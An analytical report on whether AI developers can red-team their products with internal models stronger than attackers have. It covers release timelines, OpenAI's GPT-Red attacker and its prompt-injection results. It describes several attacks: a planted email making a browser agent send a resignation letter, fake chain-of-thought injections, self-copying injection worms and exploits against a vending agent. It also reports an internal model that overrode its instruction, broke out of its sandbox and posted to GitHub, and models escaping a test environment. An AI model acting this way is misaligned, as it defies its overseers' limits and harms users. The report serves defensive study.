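# The capability lag between AI developers' internal models and the models available to attackers

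## The argument that developers can test with stronger models than attackers have

Large language models are programs that answer questions, write code and, once connected to a user's browser or inbox, act on the user's behalf. Their developers use safeguards to stop them from giving harmful help or falling under an outsider's control. These safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, account bans, and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as harmful. Attackers look for ways past the safeguards and can use other AI models to help. Developers try to find the weaknesses in their own products first, a practice they call red-teaming.

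The capability lag is the delay between when a developer can use a model of a given ability and when an attacker can. It arises from differences in access. Only the developer, and perhaps a few chosen partners, can use an internal model. The public can use a closed model, but only through the developer's service, so the developer can monitor users and ban them. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set by training). The developer cannot monitor or ban someone using a downloaded copy, and that person can often undo the model's refusal training too, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

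Most attacks on safeguards are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user.

### One model attacking another

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a small example. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can click, type and send email for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to search for prompt injections against that agent. In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took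 the instruction as genuine, and sent the resignation letter.

Before settling on an attack, the attacking model could send a draft to a simulator, get back a full record of how the agent would reason and act, and revise the draft. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked, strengthened the safeguards around it, and shipped the update. Atlas was already on the market by then. The argument below is about running the same loop before release.

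Researchers score such contests by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted harmful goals for which an attack gets the target to comply within a stated number of tries. The rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If tries are independent, an attack that works one time in ten has about a 93% chance of working at least once in 25 tries.

### The four premises

OpenAI described its long-term aim as using its access to its own models, its knowledge of its defences and its computing power "to stay ahead of external attackers". As an argument about stronger models, that hope has four premises:

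1. The developer has the strongest model.
2. A stronger model finds more weaknesses in a target's safeguards.
3. The developer can repair what its model finds before release.
4. Attackers get equally strong tools only later.

If all four premises hold, then for some time after release attackers will be using weaker models to look for flaws in places where the developer has already looked and fixed the ones it found. Each premise is a factual claim, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

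Comparing the date the developer began using a model of a given capability with the date anyone released an equally good one would settle whether the developer has the strongest model. There is a theoretical reason to expect a lead. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on computing power for training and *f* rises every year as chips and algorithms improve. A rising *f* makes any fixed level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it, but it also raises the performance the biggest spender gets for the same money. The leaders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, and everyone else reaches them later. Much like the argument here, the paper concludes that leaders could use their models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers can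 exploit them with weaker models.

That theory favours big spenders as a group, but not necessarily each developer. A developer in second place may be testing its product with an internal model weaker than one its rival already sells, in which case attackers can buy a stronger model than the developer has. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a developer's internal models are stronger than those available to attackers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies use them internally.

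Researchers can test whether stronger models find more weaknesses by holding the target fixed, varying the attacker, and counting the weaknesses each attacker finds. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, did this with many pairs of models and found that more capable models are better attackers. They relied on the capability gap, the difference in measured ability between the attacking model and the target model at one moment. They also noted that the pattern would break down if training could turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker, because general ability would then no longer be a good predictor of which models can break which targets.

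The argument also requires the developer's model to find the same weaknesses that attackers will find, not just more of them. Suppose the developer's model finds a hundred weaknesses and an attacker with a weaker model later finds three. The hundred repairs stop that attacker only if they cover those three. A strong attacking model that keeps producing variations on one trick would cover few of the weaknesses attackers find. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists diversity among the design goals for an automated attacker at OpenAI, partly because varied attacks make better training material.

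Repair is probably the weakest of the four. To test it, the developer has to run the attacking model again after training the target against the attacks that worked, because a model can learn to resist those attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Wallace and colleagues attribute this failing to earlier, smaller training sets. Developers do attempt repair before release, though how complete such repairs can be is a separate question. The trade outlet SC Media reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had trained the safety classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 partly on attacks from "internal automated red-teamers".

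*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, notes that a defender has to find every weakness because an attacker needs only one, but also that a fixed system has only finitely many. That limit helps defenders of software that nobody changes. It helps less with a language model, because the possible inputs are practically endless and every round of retraining produces a somewhat different system. The programmer Simon Willison holds that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find whatever way through remains. OpenAI does not expect a complete repair either, and compares prompt injection to scams, which defenders can make harder to carry out but are unlikely ever to eliminate. The argument can still hold without a complete repair, since developers need only remove the weaknesses that attackers' tools could find while the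 developers' models are ahead.

Whether attackers get equal tools only later depends on the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, provides a useful test for any claim that restriction gains time, which is to name the people it delays and list the substitutes each of them has. A lone fraudster may have to wait for a good open-weight model, but a government with its own laboratory may not, and somebody who steals the internal model will not. Distillation, or training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), can shorten the wait for many people at once.

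### Which internal model does the attacking

There are at least three kinds of developer attack model, and they support the first premise to very different degrees. People who make this argument often don't distinguish between them.

When a developer uses a release candidate, the model about to go on sale, to attack itself, the attacker is exactly as strong as the target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two models with the same underlying weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has the relevant ones lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Using Mythos 5 to attack Fable 5 would therefore pit a model against itself. The developer would still have advantages over an outsider, since its copy need not refuse and it can read the target's private reasoning. OpenAI credits this access with giving its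 internal attacker an "asymmetric advantage". These advantages are not a lead in capability, because on release day the public gets a model with the same weights.

A model trained specifically to attack other models gets its strength from practice. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one, which the company rewards for successful attacks and keeps separate from the models it releases. In an earlier OpenAI method, a capable general model generated harmful goals and a separate model learned to trick ChatGPT into meeting them. A trained attacker may be less capable than its target at everything except attacking, and Wallace and colleagues want theirs to work on models it was not trained against, including the next GPT. To match it, outsiders need computing power, realistic scenarios and targets to practise on, but they don't need a new generation of general models. Model release dates are therefore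 a poor guide to how long a developer's lead in trained attackers lasts.

A developer can test with a next-generation model that is already running inside the company and is more capable across the board than the one going on sale. Of the three approaches, only this one puts the developer ahead in the plain sense of the first premise. Such models exist. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, the stronger of them "heavily used" inside the company. Heavy use does not show that anyone used the successor to test the safeguards of a model awaiting release, and a successor may arrive too late for that. A developer can also combine the approaches by training its newest model to attack, so that the attacking model improves with each generation of base model.

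### A lead in months and a lead in ability

On a chart of ability against time, the gap between two rising lines can be measured horizontally or vertically. The horizontal gap is the lead in months, or how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an online tracker, calculates this lead for each open-weight model as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. This is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it.

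The vertical distance is the lead in ability, meaning how far apart the two are today. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, reports both distances. It measures the lead in ability as the difference on each day between the best score overall and the best open-weight score.

If the frontier and its followers improve steadily at the same rate, the frontier's lead in ability is that rate multiplied by its lead in months. The lead in ability can therefore grow while the lead in time shrinks. In a hypothetical case where the frontier gains one point a month and followers are six months behind, the lead is six points. If progress doubles to two points a month and the followers close to four months, the lead grows to eight points. In practice, Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index has climbed faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September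 2024. The opposite happens near a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that once further gains become small, followers can close most of the gap in performance while still arriving years late.

In a contest between attack and defence, the lead in ability seems to matter more than the lead in months. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of software defence, a developer chooses who gets a new AI model and when. The defender's success there depends on the capability gap between defender and adversary, not on the absolute level of either. Giving both sides the same model erodes the defender's head start, because building and testing a patch takes more work than producing an exploit. The lead in months still matters because repairs take time.

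### When attackers catch up with the tester

The basic timeline follows from two delays. The internal lead, *h*, is the time between a developer's first use of a capability and its first public release by anyone. The open-weight lag is *l*. Suppose a developer releases a target model on day 0, having tested it with a stronger internal model that it has only just begun to use. Let the best public closed model stand at ability *A* on that day and improve by *r* a month. After *t* months:

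- the best public closed model stands at *A* + *rt*;
- the best open-weight model, which follows the same line *l* months behind, stands at *A* + *r*(*t* − *l*);
- the testing model still stands where the public frontier will be in *h* months, at *A* + *rh*.

Open-weight attackers reach the tester's level when *A* + *r*(*t* − *l*) = *A* + *rh*, which gives

*t* = *h* + *l*.

It takes *h* months for somebody to release a model as good as the tester and another *l* months for an open-weight model to match that release. With invented values of three months for *h* and five for *l*, an open-weight model matches the tester after eight months. The tester's lead in ability over the best open-weight model is *r*(*h* + *l*) on day 0 and falls by *r* every month.

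Testing uses up part of the lead. If the developer needs two months with the internal model to attack and repair the target, *h* is two months shorter by release day, and the formula should use only what remains. For the release candidate, *h* is zero at release, so the wait is *l*. The formula does not fit a specially trained attacker well, because general progress is a poor measure of its skill.

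The derivation assumes that progress is steady and that open-weight developers repeat every advance after the same delay. But progress comes partly in jumps, and AISI cautions that the lag it measured on cyber tasks does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the most recent jumps. The derivation also gives only the date when attackers *could* search as well as the tester did. They may find a flaw the tester missed before then, or find nothing on that date if the repairs were good or the developer has since tested again with a stronger model.

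All of this assumes that the attacker relies on open-weight models. An attacker who can get the released model to cooperate has a tool as capable as the target from day 0, and waits only *h* months, rather than *h* + *l*, until a closed model as strong as the tester is on sale.

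## How long developers use models before releasing them

Anthropic has published enough dates about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to measure the internal lead *h* almost directly. Anthropic writes in the model's system card that early signs in training pointed to very strong abilities. It therefore held a 24-hour review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage internal systems, and opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided against general release. On 7 April it gave access to a few organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general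 use*.

Only Anthropic had access to the model for the first 42 days, and it then shared the model with partners for another 63 days. The public had access to a comparable model after 105 days.

"Comparable" is approximate, because Fable 5 may not have equalled Mythos Preview in every respect. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of a new model. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 only 50.3%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report of August 2026. The public never got Mythos Preview itself, but that alone doesn't matter for the internal lead, which ends when anybody releases an equally capable model. A rival could therefore have ended the lead before June, though this seems unlikely, since Anthropic reported that Fable 5 beat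 the competing OpenAI and Google DeepMind models on every benchmark.

Fable 5's safeguards automatically send certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On those subjects, the lead therefore lasted longer than 105 days against anyone who couldn't get past the safeguards.

### Which date starts the clock

Most published delays start from some other date than first internal use, and the choice can change the answer by months.

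Some estimates start from the end of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. After pretraining alone, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives. An attacking model has to pursue a goal, read the target's replies and change tactics, and it usually needs further training to do this reliably. The end of pretraining is therefore too early to count as the date when a developer has a usable attacker, although the developer could start training one then.

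First internal use is much closer to the right date. By then the developer has a model that can carry out whole tasks, and the red team can start using it the same day. The red team may have had access even earlier. Anthropic took snapshots of Mythos Preview throughout training and had a "helpful only" version without safeguards. That version would suit red-teaming well, but Anthropic gives no date for it.

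OpenAI has since divided internal use into stages. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter controls. Models based on Astra, the company's next flagship, had to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then go through a period of restricted deployment before staff could use them widely as coding agents. "First internal use" could mean the start of either restricted or wide use. For red-teaming, the earlier date is the relevant one, because a small team is enough to run an attacking model.

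Partner access lets other organisations use the model, but doesn't change how strong the developer's attacking model is. It helps attackers only if a partner misuses its access or lets somebody else in. The date when partner access begins can also be unclear. According to Anthropic's launch page, some customers ran their own tests on Fable 5 before its launch, in addition to the security partners.

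A developer's lead in general capability ends when it releases the model publicly, unless a rival has already ended it. Mythos Preview is the only case below with published dates for both first internal use and the public release of a comparable model.

### The dated cases

GPT-4 is a standard example of a long delay. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris writes that OpenAI finished pretraining the model about seven months before releasing it. A forum comment, *if the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*, gives the same interval, from August 2022 to March 2023. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, but its system card does not include the date they got access. People outside OpenAI cannot tell for how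 much of the seven months it had a model capable of carrying out attacks.

Shlegeris's other example is o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He counts ten months of secrecy, from November 2023, when the work already existed under the name Q*, to September 2024. That interval starts with a research result and includes the months OpenAI needed to turn it into a product. The delay is only nine days if counted from 3 September 2024, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got access to o1-preview. OpenAI released the model on 12 September.

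It is unclear how long Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had trained "Sonnet" nine to twelve months earlier, but two versions had come out by then, seven and three months before the remark. A forum comment calculates that the gap between training and release was two, five, six or nine months, depending on the version and the training date.

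For routine releases, the best public evidence of when a developer had a working model is the date outside evaluators first got access to it. The blogger miclchen collected these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. The time between evaluators' first access and release is a minimum for how long the developer had the model, since the developer must have a working model before sharing it and may not share it right away.

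For GPT-6 Astra, too, the public dates set only a minimum. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by 14 August 2026 OpenAI was already slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model on 3 September, with paying users to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI therefore had the model for at least 20 days before those organisations got it. The true figure is probably a good deal longer, because the system card describes a whole sequence of internal deployment, though it gives no dates.

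| Model | What the interval starts from | Start | Public release | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Shlegeris |
| o1 | Research known to exist | November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months | Shlegeris |
| GPT-4o | Outside testers' access | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks | miclchen |
| o1-preview | Outside testers' access | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days | miclchen |
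| GPT-5 | Outside testers' access | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside testers' access | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testers' access | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testers' access | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days | miclchen |
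| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 (as Fable 5) | 105 days | Anthropic, Axios |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI already slowing the release | 14 August 2026 at the latest | From 3 September 2026 | At least 20 days | Axios, Axios |

An average of these intervals would be meaningless, and the table can't show a trend, because the intervals start from different points. The two longest start from research or pretraining, and nearly all the short ones start from the day an outsider got a copy, which accounts for most of the spread. GPT-4's seven months and Opus 4.6's twelve days, for example, measure different things, so the difference between them isn't evidence that delays have fallen sharply.

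AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says developers usually use the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for "months" before releasing them. This is plausible, but only the Mythos Preview row supports it with a date of first internal use, and Anthropic described its release process for that model as novel in several ways.

### What inside knowledge is worth

Shlegeris also compares joining a leading AI company, with an employee's normal access, to owning a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well if *n* were 2.5. This is not an estimate of the internal lead, though it is easy to mistake for one. Company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he did no formal survey and would like somebody to run one.

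The estimate covers three kinds of information. In his view, the most valuable is how companies do safety work, including how they train a model's character, how they prevent misuse, and how managers react to bad news. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second. Secrets about algorithms come last, partly because open-weight models already reveal much about how training works. He leaves out the advantage of *using* the newest models, which is the advantage a red team needs.

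He also uses himself as the point of comparison, and he is a researcher who hears industry rumours and talks to company employees all the time. The number would presumably be larger for an ordinary outsider. It is also smaller because an employee of one company still has to wait for news of the others.

Shlegeris thinks that employees are now barely ahead of the public in what they know about model capabilities specifically. He cites Mythos Preview, whose evaluation results Anthropic published about a month after internal deployment (six weeks, by the dates in the system card). Anyone could read about what Mythos Preview could do from 7 April, but members of the public could not use a model that strong in an attack until June.

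Shlegeris expects the information advantage to shrink in the near term. Competitors have cut into the lead OpenAI had when it launched ChatGPT, and he doubts that the company could still hold back a leading model for seven months. According to the forum comment on internal-only deployment, delays were also either steady or getting shorter up to early 2025. But a company that pulled well ahead, for instance because its models were speeding up its own research, would feel less pressure to release. Stix and colleagues think such a company might cut back its public releases to deny competitors the benefit, and that some systems could stay internal for as long as they are in use.

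Neither mechanism explains the Mythos Preview delay very well. Anthropic faced strong competitors but still delayed the release because of the harm the model could do to other people's software.

### Stronger models still inside the companies

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that when staff used this model, it could work on its own for very long periods and kept looking for ways round obstacles that had stopped earlier models. During one evaluation it was instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack. It followed the benchmark's own rules instead and, at the point where earlier models had given up, spent an hour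 finding a flaw in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), then posted to the public site GitHub.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations and a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited internal use. Outsiders still could not use the model at least two months after OpenAI first had it. The model's persistence would be valuable in red-teaming, but OpenAI's account concerns the model's own misbehaviour and gives no sign that anyone used the model to test the safeguards of a product awaiting release.

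The GitHub episode also shows that a model's discoveries can become public while the model is still internal. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the training method in it, and several later record entries cite it.

"Model 2", Anthropic's heavily used successor to Mythos 5, gives a better idea of how large such a lead can be. As of August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which Mowshowitz translates into about a month of progress. He suspects this is too low, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a full range of general skills. The gap was much wider on the test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8%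 and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic called the improvement noticeable but smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A stronger internal model can therefore mean a modest lead, and its size depends on the measure used. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability.

By November the reported gap was larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (2026), by the Axios reporter Madison Mills, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether future frontier models should ever be released. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful"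 is not a measurement, but the companies had publicly demonstrated some of these capabilities. An Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased research version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results.

The most direct evidence is a joint statement of 5 December 2026, in which Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, "while testing unreleased models", had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, kept their methods secret, and brought forward their own move to newer standards to the first half of 2027. The argument for testing with stronger models is that developers can find weaknesses first and use the capability lag to repair them, as the two companies are now doing. They say they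 test because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

The statement only partly supports the argument, because skill at finding flaws in cryptography need not carry over to breaking a language model's safeguards. Both companies also made their findings within the same few months. If two laboratories can find a weakness independently, a third may soon find it too, and the statement itself warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

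### What outsiders cannot see

The two companies withheld the exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how old the models were at the time, as is normally the case.

Even invited inspectors see only part of a developer's internal work. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team saw internal performance data for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Details of how strong its internal models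 are would be that sort of information.

When information about developers' internal models is published, it comes late. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to having a public counterpart in less than 113 days.

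These gaps push public estimates in opposite directions. Long delays attract attention, so GPT-4, o1 and Mythos Preview are cited often, while nobody records when staff first used an ordinary upgrade. An estimate based on the famous examples will probably be too long for a typical release. Estimates based on evaluators' access dates err toward being too short, because outsiders tend to get a model near the end of the process. Unreleased models such as Model 2 have no release date, so they cannot appear in a table of release delays. If developers keep more of their best models internal, their real lead will grow and the table will increasingly understate it.

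## What a developer's own attack model finds before release

OpenAI has published little about how long it keeps its models internal, but a good deal about GPT-Red, a model it built to attack its other models. It announced GPT-Red on 15 July 2026. GPT-Red had helped to train the GPT-5.6 model family, whose system card is dated six days before the announcement.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write inputs that drew harmful text out of another. An OpenAI paper of 2024, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, extended the method to indirect prompt injections, like the one in the Atlas user's inbox. These attacks had been hard to automate because an attacker can have almost any goal, and no single grader could recognise success at all of them.

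OpenAI also counts *direct* prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the instructions of the company that set up the model. GPT-5.6 does much better against direct injections than indirect ones.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. GPT-Red played against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or fixing some code, and a harmful goal for GPT-Red, such as getting the defender to send out private data. GPT-Red may change one thing that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times and revise them based on the results before submitting a final version. The defender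 then encounters that version in the middle of its task and continues working.

GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack achieves the harmful goal within the rules. An attack that alters something a real outsider could not reach earns nothing. Defenders earn a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, since a defender that ignored everything it read would be safe but of no use. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

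Smaller experiments in the same paper explain some of these choices. Attackers that faced a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attack. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks often failed, so the attacker had been adjusting to individual targets. In another experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could also test and revise its drafts. This is the best evidence that the training method causes the improvement, because the experiment changed only the attacker.

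OpenAI trained GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, so GPT-Red started out no more capable than a model the public could already use. GPT-Red is a specially trained attacker, and its results are weak evidence of what a next-generation internal model would find.

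After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's training alongside ordinary tasks. The researchers ranked one set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area and all scenarios in which an agent writes software.

### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.5

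The best-known result comes from a rerun of a 2025 contest in which people tried to plant indirect prompt injections in a fixed set of scenarios. OpenAI reports that, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. OpenAI does not state how many scenarios there were, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error, but a gap this wide would be unlikely to be due to chance even with only 30 scenarios.

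They also do not report how many of the humans' successes GPT-Red reproduced. This omission is more important for the argument about testing before release, because repairs help only if they cover the attacks that attackers later find. The two percentages add up to 97%, so the published figures can't rule out that GPT-Red and the humans succeeded in entirely different scenarios, though this is very unlikely. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that GPT-Red would not consider. The contest could not measure whether people find new scenarios, because its organisers had fixed the scenarios in advance.

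The rerun also included an unmodified GPT-5.5. When it was limited to one attack, without testing it on the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could try drafts on the target first. GPT-Red, with the same access, did better still, even with the same number of tries. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 started from the same weights, so the entire rise from roughly human level to 84% came from access to the target and from practice, not from a stronger general model.

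In a second comparison, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. The test used ten data-theft tasks that were not in GPT-Red's training, and each attacker made three separate runs. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept succeeding. Ten tasks against one small target provide limited evidence, but the result agrees with that of the contest.

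OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live AI agent called Vendy, which runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering an item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws to Andon Labs, which built Vendy.

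### Attacks that outsiders could also find

GPT-Red's most notable discovery was a class of attack OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", in which hostile text imitates the target's private reasoning and the target mistakes it for its own. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, compares it to telling somebody that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026). These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

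Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered the same attack at about the same time as OpenAI, in a 2026 paper on prompt injection. This is some reassurance that GPT-Red finds weaknesses that other people would look for, but it also means that OpenAI had almost no lead over outside researchers on this weakness.

In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, OpenAI also required the attacker's injections to make the target repeat them where others would read them. The resulting injections behaved like a computer worm, with agents copying the hostile instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI disclosed the finding on 25 September and had seen no effect outside simulations, according to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*.

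CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the disclosure, names the models involved. An attacker built on GPT-5.4 mini found the email and file versions against a target built on the same model. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, found the version that spread through the workplace chat service Slack, with GPT-5.5 as the target. So the attacker and the target shared a base model in every case. OpenAI added the idea of looking for attacks that copy themselves. An outsider could have had that idea too, although GPT-5.5 might have refused to help them. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals it uses in training, and expects future models to resist such attacks better.

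### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 range from almost no successful attacks to nearly half, depending on the test.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Direct fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% | Wallace and colleagues |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, on average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-Red in the rerun of the 2025 contest | Under 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
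| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% | The Next Web |
| Attacks, datasets and coding scenarios held back from training | From 11% to just under 50% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | 0% | Wallace and colleagues |

The 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. OpenAI measured it on scenarios outside the training set, so GPT-5.6 had not simply memorised the right responses. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, and a different one might succeed more often. The figure also covers only direct injections. Indirect injections, which are the main danger to someone whose agent reads email and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. OpenAI published that rate on 3 August in an update to the system card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).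 It applies to Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family. The rates for the family's two cheaper models were slightly lower, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

Both rates are averages over single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 25 of them would succeed at least once about 62% of the time at the 3.77% rate, and about 1% of the time at the 0.05% rate. Real attempts are not independent, and if a few scenarios account for most of the failures, an attacker in one of those scenarios will succeed quickly, while attackers in others may never succeed.

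GPT-5.6 clearly improved on GPT-5.1, but the contest figures can't be used to calculate by how much because they measure different things. The 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, while the "under 4%" against GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts. OpenAI also ran this test without the safeguards it uses in its products, which makes the model look more vulnerable than the product would be.

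GPT-5.6 failed many of the hardest tests, which used stronger attacks or held-back scenarios. Some of those failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that noise in their tests sometimes keeps any model from a perfect score. But GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in agentic coding, even though its training included no GPT-Red attacks from that area, so some of what it learned carried over to a new kind of work.

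The replayed human attacks offer the best evidence on coverage. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one recorded success was a grading mistake. Training on a machine's attacks therefore seems to have protected the model against attacks written by people. But the contestants wrote their attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's other headline claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model of four months earlier. OpenAI does not name the older model. The Hacker News (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5, but that model's system card came out less than three months before GPT-5.6's, which doesn't match the four-month gap. A sixfold fall could also be a drop from 60% to 10% or from 6% to 1%, which are very different levels of safety.

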